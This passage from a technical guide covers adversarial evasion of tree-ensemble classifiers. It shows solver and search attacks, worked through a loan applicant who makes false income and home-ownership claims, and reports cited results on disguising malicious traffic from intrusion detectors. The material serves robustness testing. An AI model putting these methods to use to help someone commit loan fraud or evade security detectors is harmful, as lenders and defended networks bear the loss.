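The claim also requires that the attacker's budget be no higher than the tester assumed. For a utility-bounded attacker, the tester therefore needs an upper bound on the gain and a lower bound on the required profit. Kireev and colleagues use the full loan amount as the gain in their home-loan data, which suits someone who never intends to repay. On that assumption, the applicant's gain would be 14,000 instead of 3,000. The estimated cost of a combination of changes must also be no higher than its true cost. If a forger sold the applicant both documents for 550, adding the separate prices of 150 and 500 would overestimate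 the cost.

The test must also prove that no evasion exists at low prices, because a search that finds none may have missed one. Kireev and colleagues train defences that offer no such proof, and they list reliance on the estimated costs, budget and gain as the defences' main limitation.

Very low bounds may also prove nothing. Suppose the applicant's cheapest route costs 750, and the lender wants to show that she cannot succeed with a budget of 600. If the lender can only be sure that the income claim costs at least 100 and the ownership claim at least 400, and assumes that the other changes are free, the test will find an evasion for 500. That result does not show a real attack, so the lender would need better estimates. Kantarcioglu and Xi make a related objection that worst-case defences are too pessimistic because such defences ignore the attacker's utility and motives.

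### Varying uncertain prices

When prices are guesses, a tester can repeat the test with other plausible ones. For the loan applicant, the results are:

| Prices | 12,000 over 36 months | 14,000 over 60 months | Within a budget of 1,000 | Pays at a gain of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | 750 | 2,595 | 12,000 only | Both |
| She borrows the missing 2,000 elsewhere | 1,083 | 2,595 | Neither | Both |
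| The longer term costs her nothing | 750 | 650 | Both | Both |
| Kireev and colleagues' prices for income and ownership | 2,200 | 4,045 | Neither | 12,000 only |

A longer term could cost her nothing if she would rather have money now than later. At a discount rate of 1% a month, the repayments on either loan are worth exactly $14,000 today, so the longer loan becomes her cheapest route. The last row uses a price of $100 for a change of home ownership and $1 for each extra dollar of stated income, which makes the income claim cost $2,000.

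Break-even prices show which guesses matter most. With the other prices fixed, the 12,000 loan stays within a budget of 1,000 until the ownership claim costs more than 750 or the income claim more than 400. The longer loan comes within the budget only if she counts its extra interest as a cost of 350 or less. A lender choosing what to investigate should probably start with the price of a false ownership claim, since both routes need one and it accounts for two-thirds of the cheaper route's cost.

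The choice of weights can also change which of two models looks harder to evade. Chen and colleagues measured the average cost of evading their Twitter models under four sets of weights. With the weights in the earlier table, the average cost was 0.099 for one model and 0.080 for another. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 3 for the four levels, it fell to 0.051 for the first model and 0.072 for the second.

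The attacker's total budget is easier to vary than the prices of individual changes. Calzavara and colleagues raised the budget in steps from zero to a maximum and plotted the model's performance at each step. At half the maximum budget, ordinary forests and boosted trees already performed close to random guessing on a wine-quality dataset. For a lender, the equivalent plot would show the share of rejected applicants who have a valid evasion within each budget.

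This plot also covers the case where every price is wrong by the same factor. If the true prices are all twice the estimates, the plot shows the result for a budget of 1,000 at 500. The tester needs to rerun the attack only when relative prices change, such as when an ownership claim becomes more expensive or a longer term becomes cheaper, because this can change which evasion is cheapest.

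## Finding the cheapest valid evasion with a solver

The loan applicant has so few options that a tester can work out the cost of each by hand. With hundreds of trees and dozens of features, the tester needs a solver, a general-purpose program that finds the lowest-cost solution satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exists. A solver can carry out an exact attack if the tester writes the model, the rules and the costs as constraints.

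Kantchelian and colleagues showed how to do this with a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are weighted sums of variables and some variables must be whole numbers. Trees suit this format because a record's score depends only on the yes-or-no result of each split.

### Turning the trees into constraints

The program has a binary variable for each split condition, which equals 1 if the altered record meets the condition. Splits in different trees that test the same condition share a variable. The loan model needs four:

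| Variable | Equals 1 if |
|---|---|
| p₁ | The instalment is below 400 |
| p₂ | Past defaults are below 0.5 |
| p₃ | Income is below 50,000 |
| p₄ | The "own" column is below 0.5, so she is not an owner |

Each leaf also has a variable, which equals 1 if the record reaches that leaf. Four groups of constraints then reproduce the model and the attacker's goal:

- Thresholds on one feature must agree. If another tree tested for an income below 30,000, any record that met that condition would also be below 50,000, so the new variable could not exceed p₃.
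- Each tree has exactly one active leaf, so its leaf variables add up to 1.
- The active leaf must match the splits. At the top of a tree, the condition variable equals the sum of the leaf variables on its "yes" side. At a lower split, it is at least the sum for its "yes" side and at most 1 minus the sum for its "no" side, which leaves it free if the record never gets there.
- The record must receive the decision the attacker wants. For the applicant, the leaf values multiplied by their leaf variables must add up to 0 or less.

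The tester declares only the condition variables as binary, so the solver has fewer binary variables to search over. The constraints still force every leaf variable to 0 or 1.

The objective can be a distance or a price. All incomes between two neighbouring thresholds give the same score, so the attacker will choose the cheapest one, and the program needs only one price for each interval. Suppose the trees test income at 50,000 and 60,000, and each 2,000 of overstatement costs the applicant 150. Reaching 50,000 costs 150 and reaching 60,000 costs 900. If p₆₀ represents the condition "income below 60,000", the objective contains 150 × (1 − p₃) + 750 × (1 − p₆₀). Because each interval has its own price, raising a feature can cost more than lowering it.

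Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that, for tree ensembles in general, finding any record that the model gives a chosen decision is NP-complete. No known method is fast on every ensemble, so running times depend on the model and the rules.

### Adding the applicant's limits

If the trees were the only constraints, the solver could erase the applicant's past default. To prevent this, the tester fixes every condition on an immutable feature at its original value, here p₂ = 0. Cutting the unreachable branches out of the trees has the same effect and reduces Tree 2 to a constant +0.6.

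Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, used this pruning to save time. They noticed that evasions of a given model tend to change the same few features, so they locked the rest, leaving about 19% of features free on average. This made Kantchelian and colleagues' attack between 2.4 and 25.4 times as fast. But for an average of 6.4% of records, the attacks they tested missed an evasion that the unrestricted versions found. A finding of "no evasion" is conclusive for an attacker who can't change the locked features, but if any were locked only for speed, the tester has to repeat the attack with all the mutable features.

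One-hot columns need another constraint. No tree tests the "mortgage" and "rent" columns, so the tester adds p₅ and p₆ for the conditions that these columns are below 0.5. Exactly two of the three columns must be below 0.5:

p₄ + p₅ + p₆ = 2.

The instalment is harder to encode because the applicant can change it only by changing the loan. The program needs variables A for the loan amount and I for the instalment. The instalment formula is linear only when the rate and term are fixed, so the tester solves the program once for each term and keeps the result with the lower objective value. For a 36-month term, the constraint is I = 0.0332143 × A.

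The instalment must also agree with p₁:

400 × (1 − p₁) ≤ I ≤ 399.99 + 66 × (1 − p₁).

If p₁ = 1, the instalment is at most 399.99. If p₁ = 0, it is at least 400, and the upper limit rises to 465.99, enough for the full loan. This is called a big-M constraint, after the constant that switches a limit off (here 66).

### Solving the loan example

For a 36-month term, the solver minimises the total price of the changes,

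0.05 × (14,000 − A) + 150 × (1 − p₃) + 500 × (1 − p₄),

subject to these constraints, where l₁ to l₇ are the leaf variables:

| Part | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Tree 1 | l₁ = p₁; l₁ + l₂ = 1 |
| Tree 2 | l₃ = p₂; l₃ + l₄ = 1 |
| Tree 3 | l₅ = p₃; l₅ + l₆ + l₇ = 1; l₇ ≤ p₄ ≤ 1 − l₆ |
| Acceptance | −0.4l₁ + 0.5l₂ − 0.3l₃ + 0.6l₄ + 0.3l₅ − 0.5l₆ − 0.1l₇ ≤ 0 |
| Past default | p₂ = 0 |
| Home ownership | p₄ + p₅ + p₆ = 2 |
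| Loan | A = 500k, where k is a whole number from 1 to 28 |
| Instalment | I = 0.0332143 × A; 400 × (1 − p₁) ≤ I ≤ 399.99 + 66 × (1 − p₁) |

Solvers commonly use branch and bound. They first let the whole-number variables take fractions, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the cost. They then fix one variable at a time and discard any branch that has no solution or costs more than the best solution so far. One possible sequence for the applicant is:

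| What the solver has fixed | Lower bound on the cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 373 |
| She claims to own her home | 692 |
| She also states an income of 50,000 or more | 715 |
| The instalment is also below 400 | 748 |
| The loan is also a multiple of 500 | 750 |

The first bound is low because the solver can include a quarter of an ownership claim at a cost of 125. Each later row excludes a branch that has no solution. For example, the branch without the ownership claim has no solution because its lowest possible score is +0.1.

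The solver returns the cheaper of the two routes priced by hand earlier, a loan of 12,000 with both false claims, which costs 750. For a 60-month loan, the tester changes the instalment factor to 0.0222444 and adds 1,945 to the objective. The cheapest evasion is then the full 14,000 with the same two false claims, which costs 2,595, so the overall optimum is 750.

A larger big-M constant usually slows the solver, because it weakens the bounds and leaves more branches to search. If the program allowed loans of up to 40,000, the constant would have to be about 929 and the first bound would drop to 354. Kantchelian and colleagues' encoding of the trees avoids such constants for this reason.

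A solver will also exploit any flaw in the prices. Suppose the tester made the extra interest proportional to the loan, which is more accurate than a fixed 1,945. The cheapest 60-month evasion would then be a loan of 500, at a cost of about 1,394. But the price of 0.05 per dollar given up makes no sense for someone who gives up nearly the whole loan. This doesn't affect the optimum of 750, but it shows why the tester should check the returned record as well as its cost.

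### What an infeasible program proves

To test a budget of 700, the tester constrains the cost to at most 700. The program becomes infeasible, meaning no record satisfies all the constraints. For 36-month evasions, the solver can stop when the bound reaches 715, and every 60-month evasion costs more than 715.

This proves that the applicant has no evasion for 700 or less under these rules, at these prices and against these three trees. The proof doesn't cover other applicants, who start from different records, or the model after the lender retrains it. If the ownership claim cost 440 instead of 500, an evasion would exist for 690. The result would hold without the rule that loans are multiples of 500, because the cost of the cheapest evasion would fall only to 748, still above 700.

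Some solvers can also report which constraints cause the conflict. A minimal unsatisfiable core is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, but could if any one were removed. If the lender verifies home ownership, the requirement for a score of 0 or less conflicts with her fixed past default and her verified status as a tenant. Those three constraints form a core, so the lender would know that its other rules aren't needed to block her.

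*MUC-driven Feature Importance Measurement and Adversarial Analysis for Random Forest* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses these cores to guide an attack. The attack starts by allowing no changes. Whenever the solver finds no evasion, the attack widens the limits only for features in the core, and never for unchangeable features such as age. A problem can have several cores, so a feature missing from the reported one may still matter.

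### The same problem in counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a record that would have led to a different decision. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved them with an income of 40,000 instead of 30,000. Finding the smallest such change is the same optimisation problem as evasion. Researchers in this field use actionability constraints, which limit the search to changes a person can make, and plausibility constraints, which keep the altered record similar to real ones.

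An explanation should include only changes that the applicant can honestly make, but an attacker can also lie. A tester who reuses an explanation tool to find evasions may therefore need to allow changes to some fields that the tool holds fixed and adjust the penalties it assigns to changes.

*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) presents a more compact mixed-integer program called OCEAN. It treats the record's path through each tree as one unit of flow that enters at the top and goes left or right at every split. One binary variable for each level of a tree sets the direction. A hundred trees with five levels of splits each need 500 such variables, while one variable per split could require up to 3,100. Parmentier and Vidal proved that the flow never divides between branches.

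OCEAN also gives each numeric feature a value that the program can use in other constraints. It divides the feature's range at the thresholds and uses a variable between 0 and 1 for the share of each interval that lies below the value. If the thresholds for income were 30,000 and 50,000, an income of 40,000 would fill the first interval, half of the second and none of the third. The income is the sum of the filled lengths, so the tester can write linear constraints that relate it to other features. The same program can also keep some features fixed, allow others only to increase, enforce if-then rules, limit the use of a resource such as time, and weight increases and decreases differently.

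On eight datasets, with random forests of 100 trees, OCEAN took an average of 0.5 to 3 seconds to find the optimum. An earlier satisfiability-based method, MACE, took 16 to 41 seconds on four of them and exceeded the 900-second limit on the other four. But many of the optimal records were unusual. In the credit-card data, none of the 20 records met Parmentier and Vidal's plausibility standard.

An isolation forest is a set of trees that split the data at random. Unusual records tend to end up alone after a few splits, so a short average path marks an outlier. To keep altered records plausible, Parmentier and Vidal trained an isolation forest on records from the wanted class and required each altered record to have a longer average path than the most unusual 10% of them. With this constraint, all the altered records were plausible, but the average cost in the credit-card data rose from 0.03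 to 0.56.

A tester should add this constraint only if the attacker faces a similar check, such as an outlier detector at the lender.

### Choosing a solver

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, May 2026) introduced CPCF, a method based on constraint programming, and compared it with three other approaches. Constraint programming works directly with variables that have a finite list of values, and removes values that can no longer be part of a solution. CPCF represents each numeric feature by the number of the interval its value falls in. In the loan model, income would have two values, one for below 50,000 and one for 50,000 or more.

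This loses no information that the trees use, but the instalment formula needs actual amounts. A tester could add a variable for the loan amount and a table of instalments for every combination of the 28 amounts and two terms. Constraint-programming solvers can look values up in a table, so the non-linear formula would not require separate runs.

The comparison covered ten datasets, with a limit of 900 seconds for each search. For forests in which each tree casts one vote, the fastest method was MaxSAT, which turns the whole problem into true-or-false statements and minimises the total weight of those it violates. For XGBoost and for forests that average probabilities, CPCF was fastest. The table shows median times for forests of the averaging kind, with 100 trees and up to five levels of splits:

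| Dataset | CPCF | CPCF with isolation forest | OCEAN | OCEAN with isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 3.4 s | 12.2 s | 13.9 s | 50.7 s |
| Credit-card default | 3.1 s | 12.9 s | 15.7 s | 39.9 s |
| Online news | 6.3 s | 21.6 s | 41.9 s | 132.5 s |
| Spam email | 11.6 s | 43.4 s | 61.9 s | 106.7 s |

These times include building the program. CPCF and OCEAN were about equally fast without that step, so the choice between them matters less to a tester who can reuse one program for many records. Khouna and colleagues also left out the datasets' actionability rules. Locking features usually makes a search easier, but relations such as the instalment formula can make it harder, so the times are only a rough guide for a constrained attack. Vidal co-authored both OCEAN and CPCF.

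Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that mixed-integer solvers have become a thousand to a million times as fast since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. It may therefore be worth retrying exact attacks on ensembles that were too large for them a decade ago.

Another option is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which takes a logical formula that can include arithmetic and either returns values that make it true or proves that there are none. In *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) write each split as "the condition holds and the record goes left, or it does not hold and the record goes right", then add the tester's question and any known rules to the formula. This makes if-then rules easy to write, and a question can involve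 two records at once, such as whether raising one feature can ever lower the score.

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, used an SMT solver to check an XGBoost model that predicts where the ground will shift sideways in an earthquake. The model was 82.5% accurate but broke all four safety rules tested. One rule concerned weakly shaken sites far from a riverbank or similar drop. The training data contained only four such sites, so a test on held-out records would have covered little of this region, but the solver checked all of it.

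### An exact attack on intrusion detectors

Zaro used Kantchelian and colleagues' method to test a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees. The models detect attacks in a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of network traffic. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, mainly the size, number and timing of the packets they send. The server's replies, the protocol and the control flags in packet headers stayed fixed.

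Zaro limited the changes with an L-infinity ball, but took logarithms of the features before standardising them. A radius of ε therefore lets 1 + |x| grow or shrink by a factor of at most exp(εσ), where σ is the feature's standard deviation on the log scale. The median factor was 1.9 at a radius of 0.2 and 5.0 at 0.5. With these factors, a value of 999 could rise to 1,899 or 4,999. Zaro considers a doubling realistic for an attacker who controls their own packets and treats the larger radius as a stress test.

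Two searches were run before the solver, both at a radius of 0.5. One tried a fixed step up or down for each feature, and the forest still detected 99.8% of attack flows and XGBoost 99.3%. The other tried values around the trees' thresholds, and detection was 99.3% for the forest and 99.2% for XGBoost. Both searches changed one feature at a time, so they could have missed evasions that need several changes at once.

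The solver handled all the changes together. It kept whole-number features whole and each minimum, mean and maximum in the right order. Zaro ran it on up to 200 flows from each type of attack, for five versions of each model trained on different random samples. The solver found 55 evasions. It left 49 flows undecided because it either ran out of time or returned a record that did not evade the real model.

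| Model | Detection at radius 0.2 | Detection at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% to 99.9% | 98.8% to 99.3% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

The lower figure in each range includes only flows for which the solver proved that no evasion exists. The upper figure also includes the undecided flows as detected.

The solver's results do not quite match those of the searches. At a radius of 0.2, XGBoost missed 0.3% of flows under the threshold search, while the solver's figures round to zero. An exact attack finds at least as many evasions as a search on the same flows with the same limits, so the two runs may have differed in which flows they used, how they treated flows the model already missed, or how they enforced the rules. The discrepancy is small but larger than the solver's margin of uncertainty for XGBoost at that radius.

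### Why the detectors were so hard to evade

Kantchelian and colleagues found tree ensembles very easy to evade on handwritten digits, where the attacker could change every pixel. Zaro suggests that these detectors resisted evasion because many of their splits use the 40 fixed features, but did not check this. A tester could check by keeping those features fixed and removing the radius. If the solver still found few evasions, the fixed features would be protecting the model. Another run could keep the radius and let the solver change all 82 features.

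The fixed features and the data can't be the whole explanation, because two neural networks were attacked under the same limits on the same dataset, and the fixed-step search reduced detection to 18.7% for one and 66.7% for the other at a radius of 0.5. Many flows could therefore be changed within the limits to evade a neural network, but the tree models did not make the same mistakes. They may have relied more on the fixed features, or their thresholds may have been further from the attack flows.

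The data probably made the task easier too. Both tree models detected nearly every attack flow before any changes, and Zaro warns that flows from one attack session can appear in both the training and the test data. When the models were trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, detection after the searches at radii up to 0.2 fell to 98.5% for the forest and 98.2% for XGBoost. Zaro did not repeat the exact attack on this split. On a second dataset, the corresponding figures were 99.8% and 99.1%.

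Missing rules don't explain the result. Zaro checked eight exact relations, such as bytes per second equaling total bytes divided by duration, and found that 74% to 93% of the flows altered by the searches broke a relation involving a changed feature. But the exact attack allowed flows that break the relations as well as flows that obey them, so its proofs still hold when the relations are enforced. Some of the 42 features also depend partly on the server's replies, so the simulated attacker was again stronger than a real one.

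The radius is a more serious limitation. An operator who adds long pauses might multiply a flow's duration by 100 with almost no effort, and that change is larger than most of the radii Zaro tested. The proofs also apply only to altered versions of known attacks. When Zaro left one type of attack out of training and then tested on it, average detection fell to 76.2% for the forest and 40.2% for XGBoost. The study's main conclusion is that robustness to small changes does not predict how well a detector will catch new kinds of attack.

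### Ties, rounding and tolerances

Solvers and tree software can handle numbers differently, which can create false evasions or hide real ones. XGBoost sends a record left if its value is below the threshold, while scikit-learn, a common library for random forests, also sends it left if the value equals the threshold. In the loan model, stating an income of exactly 50,000 is enough to evade. If the tester wrote the left-branch condition as "50,000 or less", the solver would return a slightly higher income.

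Kantchelian and colleagues step 0.0001 past a threshold to avoid ties. The right step depends on the feature. XGBoost stores values as 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.004 apart just below 50,000, so it would round an income of 49,999.999 to 50,000.

Rounding errors can also affect scores. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 comes out slightly above zero, so a record whose exact score is 0 could still be rejected. Khouna and colleagues multiply leaf values by a billion and round them to whole numbers for CPCF, and require the wanted class to win by a small margin.

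A large big-M constant can magnify a solver's tolerance. Many solvers accept 0.99999 as 1. If the constant for the instalment were 10,000,000 instead of 66, that tolerance would let the upper limit rise by 100, and an instalment of 465 would count as below 400.

The tester should always score the returned record with the real model to catch false evasions. When the solver returns no record, there is nothing to score, so the tester needs another way to guard against a false proof that no evasion exists. The tester can loosen the program slightly, for example by accepting scores up to 0.000001 and letting a value equal to a split threshold take either branch. If the program is still infeasible, small numerical errors are unlikely to be the reason.

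### Reading an unfinished run

Exact attacks often need a time limit. Cascioli and colleagues allowed one minute for each record and six hours for each batch of 10,000. Kantchelian and colleagues' method finished on all ten XGBoost models, taking between 8 minutes and 3.7 hours, but did not finish on six of the ten random forests.

Mixed-integer and constraint-programming solvers that stop early still report the cheapest evasion found so far and a lower bound on the cost of any evasion. These can be enough for the tester to decide whether evasion is possible within a given budget. Suppose the solver stopped on the 36-month loan after finding the evasion that costs 750, with a lower bound of 715. The applicant could succeed with a budget of 800 but not with 700, and a budget of 730 would remain undecided.

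If a solver stops early, the best evasion it has found gives only an upper limit on the cheapest cost, so reporting it alone can make a model look more robust than it is. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted model to resist evasion, and the solver was still searching for the cheapest way to evade it after a day. They then gave the solver a starting solution from a faster method and reported the best evasion it found within an hour, so cheaper evasions may exist.

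Devos and colleagues make partial results more informative by dividing the possible records into regions. If the solver runs out of time on one region, they split it in two and try each half. When the tester stops the run, the solver has found an evasion in some regions, proved there is none in others, and left the rest undecided. A lender might learn that no evasion exists for stated incomes below 50,000 but higher incomes are unresolved. An expert can then check whether the unresolved records are possible, and add a rule to exclude them if they are not.

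## Searching for valid evasions when a solver will not do

A search tries one altered record after another and uses the model's answers to decide what to try next. It doesn't need the trees or the rules written as constraints, which makes it useful in four situations:

- The ensemble is too large for an exact attack to finish.
- The rules are awkwardly non-linear. If the lender's interest rate depended on the loan amount, the instalment formula would contain powers of a variable, and fixing the term would no longer make it linear.
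- The tester can see only scores or decisions, not the trees.
- The tester can run the code that computes the features but can't write it as equations. A bank's address-cleaning software is an example.

An evasion found by search is as good as one from a solver, because the tester can check it against the rules and the real model. But if a search finds nothing, an evasion may still exist.

### Universal Greedy

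Kireev and colleagues treat the attack as a path through a graph. Each node is a valid record, and an edge joins two records that differ in one feature. The length of the edge is the cost of that change. The full graph is usually enormous, so the search builds only the parts it visits. Numeric features must take values from a grid, such as multiples of 500.

Their attack, Universal Greedy, works as follows:

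1. Start at the original record.
2. List the valid records one change away that are within the budget.
3. For each one, divide the fall in the score by the price of the change.
4. Move to the record with the highest result.
5. Repeat until the decision changes or no affordable record is left.

For the loan applicant, the calculation at each step is:

| Step | Borrow 12,000 (price 100) | State an income of 50,000 (price 150) | Claim to own her home (price 500) | Score after the best change |
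|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 / 100 = 0.0090 | 0.4 / 150 = 0.0027 | 0 / 500 = 0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Done | 0.4 / 150 = 0.0027 | 0 / 500 = 0 | +0.1 |
| 3 | Done | Done | 0.4 / 500 = 0.0008 | −0.3 |

The total is $750, the same as the solver's optimum. Repaying over 60 months also lowers the score by 0.9 in the first step, but it costs $1,945, so the reduction per dollar is only 0.0005.

The first step lowers the loan directly from 14,000 to 12,000. A search that lowered it by 500 at a time would find no improvement until the fourth reduction. If the grid contained only multiples of 5,000, the search would lower the loan to 10,000 and the total would rise to 850. With a budget of 800, it would miss an evasion that exists.

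### Plateaus

A plateau is a region where single changes leave the score the same. The ownership claim is on a plateau because it doesn't affect the score until the applicant states a higher income. The search finds the claim because the income change happens to lower the score by itself.

If the leaf for high-income applicants who don't own a home held +0.3 instead of −0.1, the search could get stuck. After the smaller loan, neither false claim would lower the score on its own, but together they would lower it by 0.8. Universal Greedy would have to choose among changes that all look useless, and could spend the budget on the wrong ones.

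One remedy is to add an edge that makes both claims together for 650. Another is beam search, which keeps several candidates at each step instead of one. Kireev and colleagues tried keeping 10 and 100 candidates on the IEEE-CIS card payments. The wider searches took longer without raising the success rate, which was 45.3% in every case with a budget of $10, averaged over a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network. But the attacker could change only three features in this test (the card type, the email domain and the device type), so few evasions could depend on a long sequence of changes.

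### How close the greedy search comes to the cheapest evasion

Kireev and colleagues compared Universal Greedy with uniform-cost search, which always examines the cheapest unexamined record next and therefore finds the cheapest evasion on the grid first. Across all the models, Universal Greedy's evasions cost on average 1.80 times the minimum. The median ratio was 1, so at least half the evasions had the minimum cost, but a few cost more than 100 times the minimum.

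The prices on IEEE-CIS make such outliers possible. Suppose a new email address, at $0.20, would evade the model. The search might first change the device for $0.10 because that lowers the score more per dollar. If the new email address no longer worked on the altered payment, the search might have to buy a card for $20, bringing the total to $20.10, about 100 times the minimum.

An attacker may still accept an evasion that costs more than necessary. On IEEE-CIS, the average profit from a successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125 depending on the model, with the highest against TabNet, a neural network. In a separate test where the attacker required a minimum profit, the average reached about $200 against both TabNet and boosted trees. These figures count the full payment as the attacker's gain and leave out failed attempts.

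Uniform-cost search is practical when the attacker has few options. The loan applicant has 28 loan amounts, two terms, two useful incomes and three home-ownership categories, which make 336 possible records. A program could score all of them in under a second and prove, without a solver, that 750 is the minimum on this grid.

### Compound actions for linked features

Kireev and colleagues left out features that depend on each other, and the loan example shows why. If every edge changes exactly one feature, the applicant can't lower her instalment, because changing only the loan amount, only the term or only the instalment breaks the instalment formula. The search would never leave the records with an instalment of 465, where her lowest possible score is +0.6, so it would find no evasion.

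Letting each edge represent one action by the attacker, however many features the action changes, solves this. "Borrow 12,000" then sets the loan to 12,000, recalculates the instalment as 398.57 and has a single price of 100. In card fraud, an extra payment would be one action, and the program would recompute the 24-hour count, total and average after it. The greedy run above uses compound actions of this kind.

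A search that ignores relations between features can miss many valid evasions. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues ran an earlier graph search that does not support such relations. On the Lending Club data, it reduced one neural network's accuracy on risky loans from 68.3% to 38.9%, counting invalid records as failed attacks. MoEvA2, a search that accounts for the relations, reduced accuracy to 0.8%. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the missing relations may not explain the whole gap.

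### MoEvA2

MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters a population of candidates and keeps the best. Simonetto and colleagues introduced it along with their language for writing rules. It tries to minimise three quantities at once:

- the model's score for the unwanted decision
- the distance from the original record
- the total penalty for broken rules

The population starts as copies of the original record. Simonetto and colleagues found that this worked better than starting from random records, because the original already satisfies every rule. Each generation has three stages. In crossover, a child takes a run of neighbouring features from one parent and the rest from another. In mutation, the program randomly changes some of the child's mutable features, keeping each within its range. In selection, the program decides which records survive.

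Selection uses dominance. One record dominates another if it is at least as good on all three quantities and better on at least one. Suppose the population for the loan applicant contains these four records, with distances and penalties in scaled units:

| Record | Score | L-2 distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (14,000, instalment 465.00) | +1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 14,000, instalment 399 | +0.5 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
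| 12,000, instalment 398.57 | +0.5 | 0.065 | 0 |
| 12,000, instalment 420 | +1.4 | 0.057 | 0.013 |

The original dominates the last record, which has the same score but a greater distance and a broken rule. None of the other three dominates another, so the algorithm keeps them first. The second record is invalid, but keeping it lets the search pass through invalid records on the way to a valid evasion. If there is room for more records, the algorithm adds dominated ones, favouring variety.

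Plateaus are a problem for MoEvA2 too. A record that adds only the ownership claim has the same score as the original but is farther from it, so the original dominates it. Mutation can get past this if it happens to change income and ownership in the same child.

A tester can replace distance with price as the second quantity, which would matter for the loan applicant. For three of their four datasets, Simonetto and colleagues allowed an L-2 distance of at most 0.2 on features scaled between 0 and 1. That limit would exclude the applicant's claim to own her home, as would the norm ball with a radius of 0.1.

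### Results on random forests

The random-forest experiments date from 2021. Simonetto and colleagues compared MoEvA2 with an older attack on trees that ignores domain constraints. The table shows the share of records for which each attack succeeded:

| Dataset | Older attack, valid evasions | MoEvA2, evasions ignoring the rules | MoEvA2, valid evasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0% | 61.84% | 41.51% |
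| Botnet traffic | 0% | 7.62% | 5.41% |
| Malware | 0% | 100% | 39.30% |
| Phishing addresses | 8.50% | 32.06% | 31.89% |

The last two columns help explain why attacks failed. On malware, MoEvA2 could always fool the forest but often couldn't do so with a valid record. On botnet traffic, it rarely fooled the forest, even when invalid records counted as successes.

That low figure doesn't prove that the botnet forest is robust. Against a neural network on the same data, MoEvA2 succeeded on 12.92% of records after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. The attack on the forest also ran for 1,000 generations, but Simonetto and colleagues do not report whether its success rate was still rising at the end. A forest's score changes in steps, so the search may need more generations to find a modification that moves it.

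According to Simonetto and colleagues, Ghamizi and colleagues (2020) had used genetic search before MoEvA2 to attack an industrial credit-scoring system while respecting its constraints. That earlier attack used an objective designed for the one system and needed tuning and expert knowledge, whereas MoEvA2 needs only the list of rules.

### Learned patterns and label-only attacks

A2PM, another attack on tabular models, bases its changes on patterns in genuine records. It learns the range of each numeric feature and shifts values by random amounts within that range. For categorical features, it learns which combinations occur together and replaces one known combination with another. This avoids records with two payment cards or none, but A2PM does not capture formulas. On the lender's data, it could learn that instalments lie between 0 and 1,600, but not that they are calculated from the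 loan.

Silva and colleagues tested A2PM alongside their own tool, AURORA, against an intrusion detector built with CatBoost, a boosting library. The detector used four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between the sender's packets, the protocol and the connection's state. The attacks tried to make 737 malicious flows look harmless, and A2PM succeeded on 84.5% of them in 0.16 seconds.

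A real attacker might not be able to disguise 84.5% of those connections, because A2PM was allowed to change the protocol and the connection state, and the state depends partly on how the other machine replies. AURORA's validity check also does not test whether the four values could come from the same connection. Zaro's exact attack, which held the protocol and control flags fixed, found very few evasions of boosted trees on other traffic data.

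Silva and colleagues also ran two label-only attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack. Both start from a record that already receives the decision the attacker wants, then move it closer to the original while the decision holds. At the end, the tool rounded whole-number features and kept only the highest value in each category. HopSkipJump succeeded on 48.3% of the malicious flows and Boundary Attack on 12.2%, and each took several minutes.

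The same two attacks did much better in Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*. Against four kinds of tree ensemble, they succeeded on 98% to 100% of records in a dataset of Twitter users and another of intensive-care patients. HopSkipJump needed about 120,000 queries per record on both datasets, while Boundary Attack needed about 300 on the Twitter data and 900 to 3,500 on the patient data.

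The altered records would be hard to produce. On the Twitter data, the two attacks changed about 103 of the 109 mutable features, because they minimise distance and do not penalise the number of features changed. An outlier detector flagged every Boundary Attack record on that dataset. A tester who uses these attacks should then try to restore each feature to its original value, starting with the hardest to change, and keep every restoration that leaves the record valid and the decision unchanged.

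### When to repair a record

Repairing a record only at the end of the attack often undoes the evasion. In the loan applicant's norm-ball evasion, repairing the past defaults and the instalment restores her original application, which the lender rejects. Simonetto and colleagues saw the same thing when they used a solver to repair records from PGD, the gradient attack, against neural networks. On the botnet data, the solver made every record valid, but none still fooled the model.

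Repairing after every step lets the attack see what each change is worth once the record is valid. CAPGD, the gradient attack in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, does this by recalculating any feature that a rule defines exactly. Simonetto and colleagues also ran it without these repairs. The table shows how many risky Lending Club loans five neural networks still classified correctly:

| Network | Before the attack | No repair at each step | Repair at each step |
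|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 38.3% | 27.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 30.4% | 6.3% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| STG | 66.4% | 59.4% | 55.5% |

On the other three datasets, the difference was at most 0.2 percentage points. The loan data probably benefited because they contain exact formulas, such as the instalment formula.

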